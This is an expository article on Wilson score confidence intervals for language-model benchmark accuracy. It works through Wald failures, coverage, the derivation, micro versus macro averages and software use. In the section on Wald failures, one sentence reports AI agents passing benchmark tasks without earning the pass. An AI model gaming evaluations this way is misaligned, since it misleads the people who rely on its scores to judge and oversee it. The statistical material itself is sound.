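# Wilson Score Confidence Intervals for Language-Model Benchmark Accuracy and Macro-Averaged Scores

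## What a benchmark score estimates

A language-model benchmark is a list of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A program or a judge marks each of the model's answers right or wrong, and the share of right answers is the model's accuracy, which leaderboards use to rank models. Another list of the same length and kind would have given a somewhat different accuracy, and a confidence interval is the usual way to express how different. The Wilson score interval, which Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, is a confidence interval for such shares. Its advantage is that it remains usable when the list is short or the share is close to 0% or 100%.

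Small benchmarks are common. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, count 15 problems in AIME, a mathematics competition also used as a benchmark, and 75 contests in MLE Bench, which tests machine-learning work. FrontierMath has around 300 problems, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. When a benchmark has categories, its headline number may be the accuracy over all questions or the mean of the category accuracies, and the two need different intervals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found error bars largely missing from published scores on question-and-answer benchmarks.

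### Accuracy as a proportion

The standard treatment takes each question as a trial with two outcomes, like the toss of a biased coin. Let n be the number of questions, k the number that the model answers correctly, and p the chance that it answers a question of this kind correctly. The observed accuracy is

p̂ = k / n

and it estimates p, the true accuracy, which nobody observes. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with chance p, then k follows a binomial distribution.

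Questions differ in difficulty, so *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives each one its own probability of a correct answer, q, and treats the q's as draws from a distribution. The benchmark score then estimates the mean of that distribution. If an evaluator picks a question at random and collects one answer to it, the answer is either right or wrong, and its overall probability of being right is the mean of the q's, which is p. The binomial model therefore still applies when questions differ in difficulty, provided that the draw of the question counts as part of the trial.

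The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the score over repeated samples of questions. For a proportion it is

SE = √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / n )

With 85 right answers out of 100, the estimated standard error is 3.6 percentage points. With 340 out of 400, the accuracy is the same but the standard error is 1.8 points, because quadrupling the number of questions halves it. If p is 85% and an evaluator repeatedly draws fresh sets of 100 questions, about four sets in five would produce between 81 and 89 right answers.

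The simplest confidence interval is the score plus or minus z standard errors. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so z is 1.96 for a 95% interval (1.645 for 90%, 2.576 for 99%). For a score of 85 out of 100, this gives 85% plus or minus 7.0 points. The method works well enough when n is large and the score is not close to 0% or 100%. But a score of 25 out of 25 gives a standard error of zero, and therefore an interval of zero width, even though the model could still get other questions wrong.

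### How to read a 95% interval

The 95% describes the method that produces the interval. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, define a confidence interval as the output of a procedure that, over repeated sampling, has a set probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. If 1,000 evaluators each drew their own 100 questions from the same population, tested the same model and computed an interval by the same method, they would get many different intervals. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain p. A method for 95% intervals should produce about 950 that contain p, whether p is 50% or 98%, but some methods don't.

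Suppose one of these evaluators gets an interval from 77% to 91%. The true accuracy is a fixed number that this interval either contains or does not, so we can't say it has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage describes a long run of intervals from valid models, not any single interval.

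Morey and colleagues show the difference with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger, the procedure reports an interval that contains every real number; otherwise it reports an empty interval. Its coverage is exactly 50%, but once the observations are in, we know whether the interval contains the mean, so 50% is not the probability that it does. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the probability still applies once a sample has been drawn and wrote, "The answer is obviously in the negative".

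Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made almost no difference. The test was strict, since one of the false statements was the familiar "we can be 95% confident" phrase, and later researchers criticized its design. But studies with other questions also found high error rates. Even *What are confidence intervals?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first describes a range "likely to contain" the true value before it gives the correct account.

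According to the review, about 83% of future results fall inside the first result's 95% interval, rather than the 95% many researchers expect, because the second result has sampling error too. A second set of benchmark questions will therefore quite often give a score outside the first set's interval even when nothing is wrong.

The evaluator can say that the interval comes from a method that captures the true accuracy in 95% of samples, if the assumptions hold. Greenland and colleagues also correctly describe the interval as the set of values that a test at the 5% level would not reject, so the values inside are more compatible with the data than the values outside. Wilson's interval follows this description directly. Someone who wants a probability for p needs a Bayesian credible interval. Bowyer and colleagues explain that such an interval does contain p with 95% probability, but it also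 requires a prior distribution for p.

### These questions, or questions like these

The phrase "repeated samples" does not specify what varies from one sample to the next. The evaluator has to decide this before computing anything, because it determines what the interval estimates.

One possible target is the model's accuracy on exactly these n questions, in which case only the answers vary from run to run. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) attributes this variation to random sampling in text generation, the unpredictable order of operations in parallel computing, and differences in floating-point arithmetic. If a model always gave the same answers, one run would determine this accuracy exactly.

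The other target is the model's accuracy over a wider population of questions, with the benchmark's n questions treated as a random sample from it. Miller calls this population a super-population and describes it as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

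*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers every time it is run. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. B is certainly better on this list, but the result is very weak evidence that B has greater ability. The number of right answers in a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of two questions could easily come from the choice of questions.

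The variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome splits accordingly:

p (1 − p) = variance of q across questions + mean of q (1 − q)

The first term on the right reflects the choice of questions, and the second reflects the randomness of the answers. The binomial standard error uses their sum, so a binomial interval, including Wilson's, is an interval for accuracy over the population. For the fixed set, only the second term matters, and the binomial interval is generally too wide, as NIST's *New Report* also found for intervals around a simple average. In Miller's example, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6, which add up to 1/4. With 100 questions, the standard error is then 5.0 points for the population and about 4.1 for the fixed set. In Wang's example, the standard error for the fixed set would be zero.

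For most benchmarks the population is the sensible target, since few people care about the particular questions. Wang allows exceptions, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) considers an intermediate case, in which the benchmark is treated as a finite population and the model answers only some of its questions, to save money. The uncertainty then comes from the questions left out, and it would disappear if the model answered them all. The ordinary binomial interval does not account for this.

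A binomial interval for the population assumes that the questions are independent draws and that each contributes one answer, marked right or wrong. Several questions about the same passage may not be independent. Asking each of n questions five times and counting 5n trials violates the one-answer assumption, and Miller warns that a standard error computed from such a pooled count is invalid.

Benchmark questions are mostly not drawn at random. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) acknowledges that someone may have picked the examples by hand, but still models them as independent draws. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, object that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample from any real-world distribution of interest, and that the distribution of interest depends on the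 use. This objection seems correct. The interval still has some value, but it applies to a narrower population, something like "questions that the same people would have written by the same process". A larger n does not help determine whether those questions resemble the work of a particular hospital or law firm.

### Micro and macro averages

Suppose that a benchmark has J categories, and that the model answers k_j of the n_j questions in category j correctly, for a category accuracy of p̂_j = k_j / n_j. The micro average pools all the questions:

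micro = (k_1 + … + k_J) / (n_1 + … + n_J)

The macro average is the plain mean of the category accuracies:

macro = (p̂_1 + … + p̂_J) / J

The micro average is also a mean of the category accuracies, but it weights each category by its share of the questions. The following made-up results for one model show the effect of these weights.

| Category | Correct | Questions | Accuracy | Weight in micro | Weight in macro |
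|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 400 | 90% | 67.2% | 20% |
| B | 85 | 100 | 85% | 16.8% | 20% |
| C | 48 | 50 | 96% | 8.4% | 20% |
| D | 25 | 25 | 100% | 4.2% | 20% |
| E | 12 | 20 | 60% | 3.4% | 20% |
| All | 530 | 595 | micro 89.1%, macro 86.2% | 100% | 100% |

The macro average is 2.9 points lower than the micro average, mainly because the model does badly in category E, which has only 20 questions. One more right answer in E would raise the macro average by 1 point and the micro average by 0.17 points. One more right answer in A would raise the macro average by 0.05 points. The micro average is a single proportion, 530 out of 595, so the binomial treatment applies to it directly. The macro average is a mean of five proportions that differ greatly in reliability, and its standard error needs a separate calculation. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintenance decisions for industrial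 equipment, reports both a micro accuracy over roughly 5,000 questions and a macro accuracy over 16 types of equipment.

The gap between the two can be much larger than in this example. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of text classification*, a textbook chapter, gives results for a simple classifier that sorted news articles into 90 classes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80% by micro average and 47% by macro average, because the classifier did poorly on classes with few training examples. The chapter concludes that micro averages measure performance on the large classes, and it recommends macro averages for a sense of performance on the small ones.

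Switching between macro and micro averages may change rankings less than scores. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genomic data, uses a macro average over 13 categories so that those with the most tasks do not dominate (30 of the 100 tasks concern histone modifications). The order of its 40 models was almost the same under micro averages, with a rank correlation of 0.988. *TasteBench* (2026), which tests predictions about the taste of foods, uses a micro average over comparisons between pairs of products as its main score. Its smallest category, with 5 products, supplies at most 10 pairs, and its largest, with 18, supplies up to 153. The same model still came first under the macro average. Rankings could change more on a benchmark where one model's weakness is in a small category.

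The choice should depend on what the reader wants to know. The micro average estimates the share of right answers when questions arrive in the benchmark's own proportions. This is useful if those proportions mean something, for example if the developers sampled the questions from a log of real requests. The macro average makes more sense if every category matters equally, or if the category sizes only reflect how easy the questions were to collect. *DiagnosticIQ* recommends reporting both and associates the micro average with precision. Precision is a weak reason to prefer it, because a narrow interval is not much help if the average doesn't measure what the reader wants to know. Some readers need a different weighting. For example, a user with half of all tasks in category E and the rest spread evenly over the other four should weight the accuracies that way, which gives 76.4%.

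## Computing an interval for one accuracy: Wald and Wilson

Statisticians call the simplest interval for an accuracy, the score plus or minus z standard errors, the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / n )

*Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) traces the Wald interval back to Laplace in 1812, and most students still learn it first. *Confidence Interval for a Binomial p* (CHANCE, 2024), an article about teaching statistics, objects that many influential textbooks continue to advocate it. The Wilson interval needs the same three numbers, k, n and z, and only a little more arithmetic. For 300 right answers out of 500, the two intervals agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. For 49 out of 50, the Wald interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9% and the Wilson interval from 89.5% to 99.6%.

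### Where the Wald interval fails

The Wald formula uses the observed accuracy both as the centre of the interval and to estimate the standard error. Near 100%, a lucky draw of questions raises the score and shrinks the estimated standard error, so the interval is too high and too narrow. An unlucky draw near 0% makes the interval too low and, again, too narrow.

The Wald interval has zero width when the score is 0% or 100%, as with 25 out of 25 earlier. Strong models often get perfect scores on short tests, and some evaluations count rare events. For example, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers benchmark tasks that AI agents pass without having earned the pass. It reports Wilson intervals because many of its rates are close to zero, and a zero-width Wald interval at 0% would imply certainty.

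A few errors are enough to give the interval some width, but then it can extend past 100%. This happens when z √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / n ) is larger than 1 − p̂. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives a condition on the share of wrong answers:

1 − p̂ < z² / (n + z²)

Bowyer and colleagues state the same condition in a slightly different form. For a 95% interval and a test of at least 14 questions, the upper limit exceeds 100% exactly when the model gives one, two or three wrong answers. By symmetry, one, two or three right answers put the lower limit below 0%. In real results from the software company LangChain's 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found some Wald intervals that extended outside the possible range and others that had no width.

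Low coverage is the most serious fault, because it also affects intervals that look normal. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage of the 95% Wald interval for many combinations of p and n and found that it changes erratically. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% if p is 10.6% but 91.1% if p is 10.7%. Coverage can also fall as the sample grows. With p at 50%, it is 95.1% for 17 trials and 91.9% for 40.

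Their most extreme example has p at 0.5%, which for this purpose is the same as a true accuracy of 99.5%. Coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 questions and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the interval for a result with exactly one wrong answer just reaches down to 99.5% with 591 questions but not with 592. That result has a probability of about 15%, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points.

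Textbooks usually add a rule for when the Wald interval is safe. A common one requires the expected numbers of right and wrong answers, np and n(1 − p), to both be at least 5. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can check this, because p is unknown. The rule is also too weak. With p at 50% and 40 questions, both expected numbers are 20, yet coverage is the 91.9% given above. For large n, the worst coverage the rule permits is at most 87.5%, and raising the threshold from 5 to 10 raises that bound only to 92.6%.

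### Coverage for 50 questions and a true accuracy of 98%

We can calculate coverage exactly, without simulation, because a test of n questions has only n + 1 possible results. For each k, the binomial distribution gives the probability of k right answers. The coverage is the sum of these probabilities over every k whose interval contains p. The following table shows this calculation for the 95% Wald interval, with n = 50 and p = 98%.

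| Right answers | Probability | Wald interval | Contains 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.42% | 100% to 100% | no |
| 49 | 37.16% | 94.1% to 101.9% | yes |
| 48 | 18.58% | 90.6% to 101.4% | yes |
| 47 | 6.07% | 87.4% to 100.6% | yes |
| 46 | 1.45% | 84.5% to 99.5% | yes |
| 45 | 0.27% | 81.7% to 98.3% | yes |
| 44 or fewer | 0.05% | upper limit 97.0% or lower | no |

The rows marked "yes" add up to 63.5%, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 64% of the time. Almost all of the misses come from perfect scores. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 50 questions right more than a third of the time (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364), and the evaluator then reports 100% with no uncertainty.

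Coverage gets worse as the true accuracy approaches 100%. At 99.9%, the model gets a perfect score 95.1% of the time, so the Wald interval contains the true value in only 4.9% of samples. Brown and colleagues note that for any fixed number of questions, coverage falls to zero as the true accuracy approaches 0% or 100%, so a longer test only moves the problem closer to those extremes.

### Deriving the Wilson interval

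In *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (1927), Wilson kept the normal approximation but changed the standard error. The derivation treats a confidence interval as the set of values that a test would not reject.

Take any candidate value p for the true accuracy. If it were correct, the standard deviation of the score would be √( p (1 − p) / n ), with nothing left to estimate. The test therefore keeps the candidate if the observed accuracy lies within z of these standard deviations:

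| p̂ − p | ≤ z √( p (1 − p) / n )

This is a score test, where "score" means the slope of the log-likelihood, not a benchmark score. The Wald interval comes from a similar test with p̂ in place of p under the square root.

The two tests can give different results for the same candidate. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right and the candidate is 94%. If 94% were the true accuracy, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the observed 98% would be 1.7 standard errors away, so the score test keeps the candidate. The Wald test uses the standard error at 98%, which is 1.4 points, and rejects 94% because it is 2.9 standard errors away. The results are reversed for a candidate of 99.5%. The standard error at 99.5% is 0.7 points, so the score test rejects it at 2.1 standard errors, while the Wald test keeps it at 1.1.

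To find the limits of the interval, we solve for the values of p at which the test only just keeps the candidate. Squaring both sides and multiplying by n gives

n (p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p (1 − p)

and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic inequality:

(n + z²) p² − (2np̂ + z²) p + np̂² ≤ 0

The coefficient of p² is positive, so the curve opens upwards and the inequality holds between its two roots. In the quadratic formula, the expression under the square root simplifies:

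(2np̂ + z²)² − 4 (n + z²) np̂² = z² ( z² + 4np̂ (1 − p̂) )

The roots are therefore

[ 2np̂ + z² ± z √( z² + 4np̂ (1 − p̂) ) ] / [ 2 (n + z²) ]

Since np̂ is just k, the number of right answers, we can split this into a centre and a half-width:

centre = ( k + z²/2 ) / ( n + z² )

half-width = z / ( n + z² ) × √( np̂ (1 − p̂) + z²/4 )

The Wilson interval is the centre plus or minus the half-width. Many publications divide the top and bottom by n, so their formula contains the factor 1 / (1 + z²/n) and looks different, but it gives the same interval.

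### Reading the centre and the half-width

The centre is what the accuracy would be if the test had z² extra questions and the model got half of them right. For a 95% interval, z² is 3.84, so the formula in effect adds 3.84 questions and 1.92 right answers. Agresti and Coull write the centre as a weighted average of the observed accuracy and 1/2:

centre = p̂ × n / (n + z²) + 1/2 × z² / (n + z²)

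With 100 questions, the observed accuracy has a weight of 96.3%, so a score of 98% gives a centre of 96.2%. With 20 questions, the weight is only 83.9%. The shift towards 50% is therefore larger on shorter tests. It is also larger for scores further from 50%, and it is zero for a score of exactly 50%.

The half-width can be read similarly. Its square, divided by z², is a weighted average of two variances, with the same weights as before. These are the variances of a proportion at the observed accuracy and at 1/2, both computed with a sample size of n + z². The variance at 1/2 is never zero, so the interval always has some width.

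The centre is a step in the calculation, and a leaderboard should still print the observed accuracy as the score, partly because the centre depends on the confidence level. For 98 correct answers out of 100, the centre is 96.2% in a 95% interval and 95.0% in a 99% interval.

These pseudo-observations also helped revive the method. Statisticians had known for some time that the Wald interval performed poorly, but introductory courses kept it because it was simple. Agresti and Coull recommended teaching Wilson's interval instead, and offered a shortcut for those who found its formula too awkward. At 95% confidence z² is close to 4, so students can add two right answers and two wrong ones, then apply the Wald formula to the new totals. For 98 out of 100, this gives 100 out of 104 and an interval from 92.5% to 99.8%. Wilson had already mentioned the fraction (k + 2) / (n + 4) in 1927. Agresti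 and Coull proposed calling the score interval "the Wilson method" because Wilson's note came before the famous papers by Neyman and Pearson on confidence intervals. Brown and colleagues adopted the name three years later.

### Why the limits stay between 0% and 100%

The quadratic shows why a Wilson limit cannot fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Its value is np̂² at p = 0 and n(1 − p̂)² at p = 1. These values cannot be negative, so neither 0 nor 1 can lie strictly between the roots. At p = p̂ the value is −z²p̂(1 − p̂), which is zero or negative, so the interval always contains the observed accuracy. Since the observed accuracy is between 0 and 1 and the interval cannot extend past either end, the whole interval lies within that range.

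The same result follows more directly from the test. A model with a true accuracy of 100% would never make a mistake, so a single wrong answer is enough to reject that value. The upper limit is therefore 100% only for a perfect score.

For a perfect score, the lower limit has a simple form. With p̂ = 1, the condition at the limit becomes n (1 − p)² = z² p (1 − p). Dividing by 1 − p and solving gives

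lower limit = n / (n + z²)

For 30 right answers out of 30, the lower limit is 30 / 33.84 = 88.6%. A perfect score on the 15 problems of AIME gives a lower limit of 79.6%, and a perfect score on 100 questions gives 96.3%. A model must answer at least 73 questions, all correctly, for the lower limit to reach 95%, and at least 381 for it to reach 99%.

If the model gets nothing right, the upper limit is z² / (n + z²), or 11.4% for 30 questions. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) described an injury after a fight to four AI models and coded 30 responses from each model in each of three conditions. In the text interface, each of the four models advised medical care in all 30 of its responses, which gives an interval from 88.6% to 100%. When the same request went through the developers' programming interface, no model asked whether the user was safe, so the interval for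 each is 0% to 11.4%. Lee and colleagues warn that the intervals describe variation within a condition and do not extend to other scenarios, because the study used only one.

### Wilson's coverage can fall short too

Wilson does much better than Wald on the same 50-question example, though its coverage is still below 95%. With a true accuracy of 98%, the Wilson intervals for 50, 49 and 48 right answers all contain the true value. The interval for 47 runs from 83.8% to 97.9%, so it narrowly misses. The probabilities of getting 50, 49 or 48 right answers add up to a coverage of 92.2%, compared with 63.5% for Wald.

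A slightly different true accuracy changes this figure a good deal. At 97.9%, the interval for 47 right answers contains the true value, and coverage rises to about 98%. At 99.65%, even the interval for 49 out of 50 lies entirely below the true value, so only a perfect score gives an interval that contains it, and coverage drops to about 84%. Brown and colleagues show that this dip near each end of the scale does not disappear as n grows. It becomes narrower and moves closer to 0% or 100%, but coverage at its lowest point settles at about 83.8%.

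Agresti and Coull calculate that, with 50 questions, the coverage of the 95% Wilson interval is below 90% for only 0.3% of possible true accuracies. This is reassuring for most benchmarks, but less so for one that the best models have nearly solved, because their true accuracies may fall in that narrow range.

In the 98% example, every Wilson interval that misses the true accuracy lies below it. The normal approximation treats the score as symmetric around p, but near 100% the real distribution has a long tail on the low side, so the upper limit tends to be too low. For example, the interval for 98 out of 100 runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. Ideally, if the true accuracy were at either limit, a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability. At the lower limit, a model would get 98 or more right 2.6% of the time, close to the ideal. At the upper limit, it would get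 98 or fewer right 10.5% of the time. The lower limit is therefore more trustworthy here, and it is usually the one that matters for a high score. The upper limit isn't reliable enough to rule out a true accuracy of 99.5%.

### Worked examples

For 98 right answers out of 100, the Wald calculation is short. The standard error is √( 0.98 × 0.02 / 100 ) = 1.4 points, and 1.96 times this is 2.7 points, so the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%. The Wilson calculation takes a few more steps:

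centre = (98 + 1.92) / (100 + 3.84) = 99.92 / 103.84 = 96.2%

half-width = 1.96 / 103.84 × √( 1.96 + 0.96 ) = 3.2 points

The first 1.96 in the half-width is z, and the second is np̂(1 − p̂), which happens to have the same value here. The Wilson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%, extending 5.0 points below the score and 1.4 points above it. (The upper limit is 99.4498%, so a table may show 99.5% if the limit was first rounded to 99.45%.)

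The made-up benchmark with five categories gives a wider range of cases. These are the 95% intervals for each category and for all the questions together:

| Category | Correct | Accuracy | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 of 400 | 90% | 87.1% to 92.9% | 86.7% to 92.6% |
| B | 85 of 100 | 85% | 78.0% to 92.0% | 76.7% to 90.7% |
| C | 48 of 50 | 96% | 90.6% to 101.4% | 86.5% to 98.9% |
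| D | 25 of 25 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 86.7% to 100% |
| E | 12 of 20 | 60% | 38.5% to 81.5% | 38.7% to 78.1% |
| All | 530 of 595 | 89.1% | 86.6% to 91.6% | 86.3% to 91.3% |

The choice of method hardly affects the interval for the micro average in the last row, but it matters a lot for categories C and D. The Wald interval makes D look like the most certain result in the table, although it rests on only 25 questions. The Wilson intervals for D (25 of 25 correct) and A (360 of 400) have almost the same lower limit.

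In category E, the Wilson interval is about 39 points wide and the Wald interval about 43. Agresti and Coull show that the Wilson interval is narrower whenever the observed accuracy is within √( (n + z²) / (8n + 4z²) ) of 1/2. This distance is always more than 0.35, so Wilson is narrower for any score from 15% to 85%, whatever the number of questions. For example, with 50 right answers out of 100, the half-widths are 9.6 points for Wilson and 9.8 for Wald.

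Outside that range, the Wilson interval is usually a little wider. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with recall, the share of relevant items that a model finds. A model that finds 264 of 300 items has a recall of 88%, with a Wald interval from 84.3% to 91.7% and a Wilson interval from 83.8% to 91.2%. The widths differ by only about 0.02 points, but the Wilson interval sits about half a point lower. With 30 items, the same recall gives 76.3% to 99.6% for Wald and 71.9% to 95.5% for Wilson, a shift of more than 4 points. (A recall of exactly 88% is impossible with 30 items, since it would mean finding 26.4 of them, but the formulas still work.) The Wald interval's main weakness is therefore its position, and widening it would be a poor fix.

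The two intervals converge as the number of questions, n, grows. The distance between their centres shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the width of either interval shrinks only as 1/√n. A score of 98% on 1,000 questions has a Wald interval from 97.1% to 98.9% and a Wilson interval from 96.9% to 98.7%. With 10,000 questions, both run from 97.7% to 98.3%. Wilson also works for large tests, so there is no need for a rule about when to switch methods.

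### Computing it in software

In Python, the interval is available through SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci*, which belongs to a widely used library for scientific computing:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

ci = binomtest(k=98, n=100).proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
print(ci.low, ci.high)
```

This prints limits of about 0.92999 and 0.99450. The code has to name the method because the default, "exact", computes the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval, which for 98 out of 100 is 93.0% to 99.8%. Naming both arguments, as above, is also safer. Bowyer and colleagues' example code passes the method first and the confidence level second, the reverse of the order SciPy expects, which causes an error.

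SciPy accepts only whole numbers for k and n. Someone who has only a published percentage can recover k by multiplying the accuracy by the number of questions and rounding. For example, 84.7% on 300 questions gives 254 correct answers. If the product is far from a whole number, the published score is probably an average over several runs or categories, or includes partial credit. In that case, the formula for a single proportion may not apply.

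Another Python library, statsmodels, computes the same interval with proportion_confint(98, 100, method="wilson"). By default, it computes the Wald interval and cuts off any part below 0% or above 100%. A user who forgets to name the method gets 95.3% to 100% and can't see that the interval extended past 100%. Cutting the interval off doesn't improve its coverage, because no true accuracy lies in the removed part.

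### Why a Wilson interval needs two limits

Many tables report uncertainty in a single column, with entries such as "98.0 ± 3.2". This format suits the Wald interval, which is symmetric around the score. A Wilson interval is centred on a different value unless the score is exactly 50%, so printing the score plus or minus the Wilson half-width gives an interval that is neither Wald nor Wilson.

For 98 out of 100, the Wilson half-width is 3.2 points, and "98.0 ± 3.2" means 94.8% to 101.2%. The upper limit is again impossible, and the lower limit is 1.8 points too high. For 30 out of 30, the half-width is 5.7 points, so the table entry would be "100.0 ± 5.7". A reader would conclude that the true accuracy is probably at least 94.3%, but the Wilson lower limit is 88.6%.

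This mistake can lower coverage as much as using Wald in the first place. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 96%, Wilson's interval contains the true value in 95.1% of samples. If the evaluator prints the score plus or minus the Wilson half-width, coverage falls to 86.7%, the same as for the Wald interval. The difference again comes mainly from perfect scores, which occur 13% of the time. The printed interval for a perfect score is 100% plus or minus 3.6 points, which leaves out 96%. At some other true accuracies, including 98%, the error goes the other way, and the misprinted interval covers the true value more often than it should.

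Printing both limits avoids the problem, for example "98.0% (93.0% to 99.4%)". Lee and colleagues do this for each of their 60 results. If a table has no room for both limits, it can give the two distances separately, as in "98.0 (+1.4, −5.0)". In an existing table, the error is easiest to spot in a row with a perfect score. A Wald interval would show ± 0 there, so "100.0 ± 5.7" suggests that someone computed a Wilson interval and kept only its half-width. Doubling the printed number in that row gives the correct distance to the lower limit. For other rows, the reader has to recompute the interval from k and n.

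## How Wilson intervals compare with other methods on small test sets

The Wilson interval is one of several that improve on the Wald interval, and statistical software offers most of them. These improved intervals are nearly identical for many scores. The choice among them matters mainly for small test sets and for models that make few or no mistakes.

### Seven intervals for a 20-question test

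The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. If a model gets k questions right, the lower limit is the true accuracy at which it would get k or more right 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which it would get k or fewer right 2.5% of the time. Coverage never falls below 95%, but it is usually well above that, so the interval is wider than necessary.

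The Agresti–Coull interval uses the Wald formula with Wilson's centre in place of the observed accuracy and n + z² in place of n. This extends the shortcut of adding two right and two wrong answers to any confidence level. The interval always contains the Wilson interval, and its upper limit can exceed 100% when accuracy is near 100%.

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution for p and update it with the results. If the prior is uniform, meaning that all accuracies are equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0% and 100% and adds 1/2 to each count instead of 1. Brown and colleagues recommend a version of the Jeffreys interval that sets the upper limit to 100% after a perfect score.

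The percentile bootstrap draws n results at random, with replacement, from the n observed results and computes the accuracy of this new sample. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these accuracies.

| Method | 18 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 75.0% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
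| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 68.7% to 98.4% | 81.0% to 102.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 71.6% to 97.9% | 88.3% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

With 18 correct answers, the last five methods put the lower limit between 68% and 72%, while Wald and the bootstrap put it at 75% or higher. With a perfect score, the Jeffreys lower limit is more than 4 percentage points above Wilson's. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too high in this case, and their modified version replaces it with the Clopper–Pearson limit of 83.2%.

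After a perfect score, the bootstrap interval has zero width, just as the Wald interval does. If all 20 observed answers are right, every resample also consists of 20 right answers. Drawing more resamples doesn't help. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 for each interval, and their bootstrap intervals for perfect scores on 15 problems from the 2025 AIME still had zero width.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, proposes adding one right and one wrong answer to the data before resampling. For 20 correct answers out of 20, this gives an interval from 86.4% to 100%. In Anglin's simulations, with 10 to 250 questions and true accuracies from 50% to 95%, coverage was consistently at or above 95%. The method is most useful for metrics such as F1, which have no Wilson formula. For plain accuracy, the Wilson interval is sufficient and requires no resampling.

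### Average and worst-case coverage

Coverage depends on the true accuracy, so a study that compares methods has to summarize coverage over many possible accuracies. It can report the average or the minimum coverage. The average can look fine even if coverage is too low for some models. For example, if a method's 95% intervals have 100% coverage at half of the true accuracies and 90% at the other half, the average is 95%.

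Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over 100 true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They simulated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Wald and bootstrap intervals covered the true accuracy less often than intended at every size. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval covered it 92.5% of the time, about what z = 1.78 would give if the normal approximation were exact. Wilson and uniform-prior Beta intervals stayed close to the intended coverage even on the smallest tests.

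The Beta interval does well here partly because its average coverage is exactly 95% when the true accuracies come from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small tests, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

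*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives both summaries. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations, and uses simulations to test candidate methods for the package's defaults. For right-or-wrong scores, one set of simulations covers 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98% and tests of up to 100 questions, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of accuracy and test size. A second set draws small samples from real benchmark results and treats the model's score on the full benchmark as the true accuracy.

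| Method | Average coverage, simulated | Lowest coverage, simulated | Average width, simulated | Average coverage, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points | 95.6% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 points | 95.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points | 97.5% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 90.6% |
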